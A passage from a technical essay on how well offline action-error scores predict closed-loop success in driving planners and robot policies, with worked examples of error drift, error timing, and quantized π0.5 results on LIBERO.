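SafeDrive has the best safety measures of the eight but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to penalties for slow driving. Those penalties can't explain it because, by their own account, slow driving is reported separately and the time limit is relaxed in the version of the driving score used in this comparison. They also suggest that small delays grow during a route, for example when a slightly slow car misses a green light. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

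Comparing different systems is also unlike comparing a policy with its rounded copy. A planner can depart from the human's path because it has found another good route, whereas rounding changes actions without regard to whether the new ones are good. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo study which found that offline error and driving failures followed a regular curve within one family of networks but not across different families. An offline score may therefore work better for tracking successive versions of one system than for ranking unrelated ones.

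### When the size of an error matters

An offline score predicts success best when the policy's drift is close to the limit the task tolerates. Suppose a task in the first section's system, with k = 0.9, succeeds if the drift stays below 0.5. Two policies with constant action errors of 0.002 and 0.036 drift by at most 0.02 and 0.36, so both succeed despite an eighteenfold difference in error. If a harder version of the task tolerates only 0.3, the policy with the larger error fails. With k = 1.1, the drifts reach about 2.3 and 42 after 50 steps, and both policies fail.

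If the larger error alternates in sign, its drift with k = 0.9 never exceeds 0.036, and the policy passes even the harder version. The timing of an error also affects drift. With k = 1.1, a single error of 0.01 at the first of 50 steps grows to about 1.07, but the same error at step 45 grows only to 0.016. Averaging error sizes over recorded states can hide all these differences.

Many small errors are also harmless because they barely reduce the expected reward. If the policy already takes the best action in a state and the expected reward changes smoothly with the action, the reward curve is flat at that point, so a small error reduces reward roughly in proportion to its square. For example, if a 3.6% error lowered success by one percentage point, a 0.2% error, which is eighteen times smaller, would lower it about 324 times less, or by about 0.003 points. A robot test with a few thousand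 episodes could not reliably detect either loss.

Trained policies are not perfect, so an error can also improve an action. This may be why one of Chen and colleagues' 2-bit versions of π0.5 succeeded in 98.1% of the 2,000 standard LIBERO episodes, compared with 96.4% for the original.
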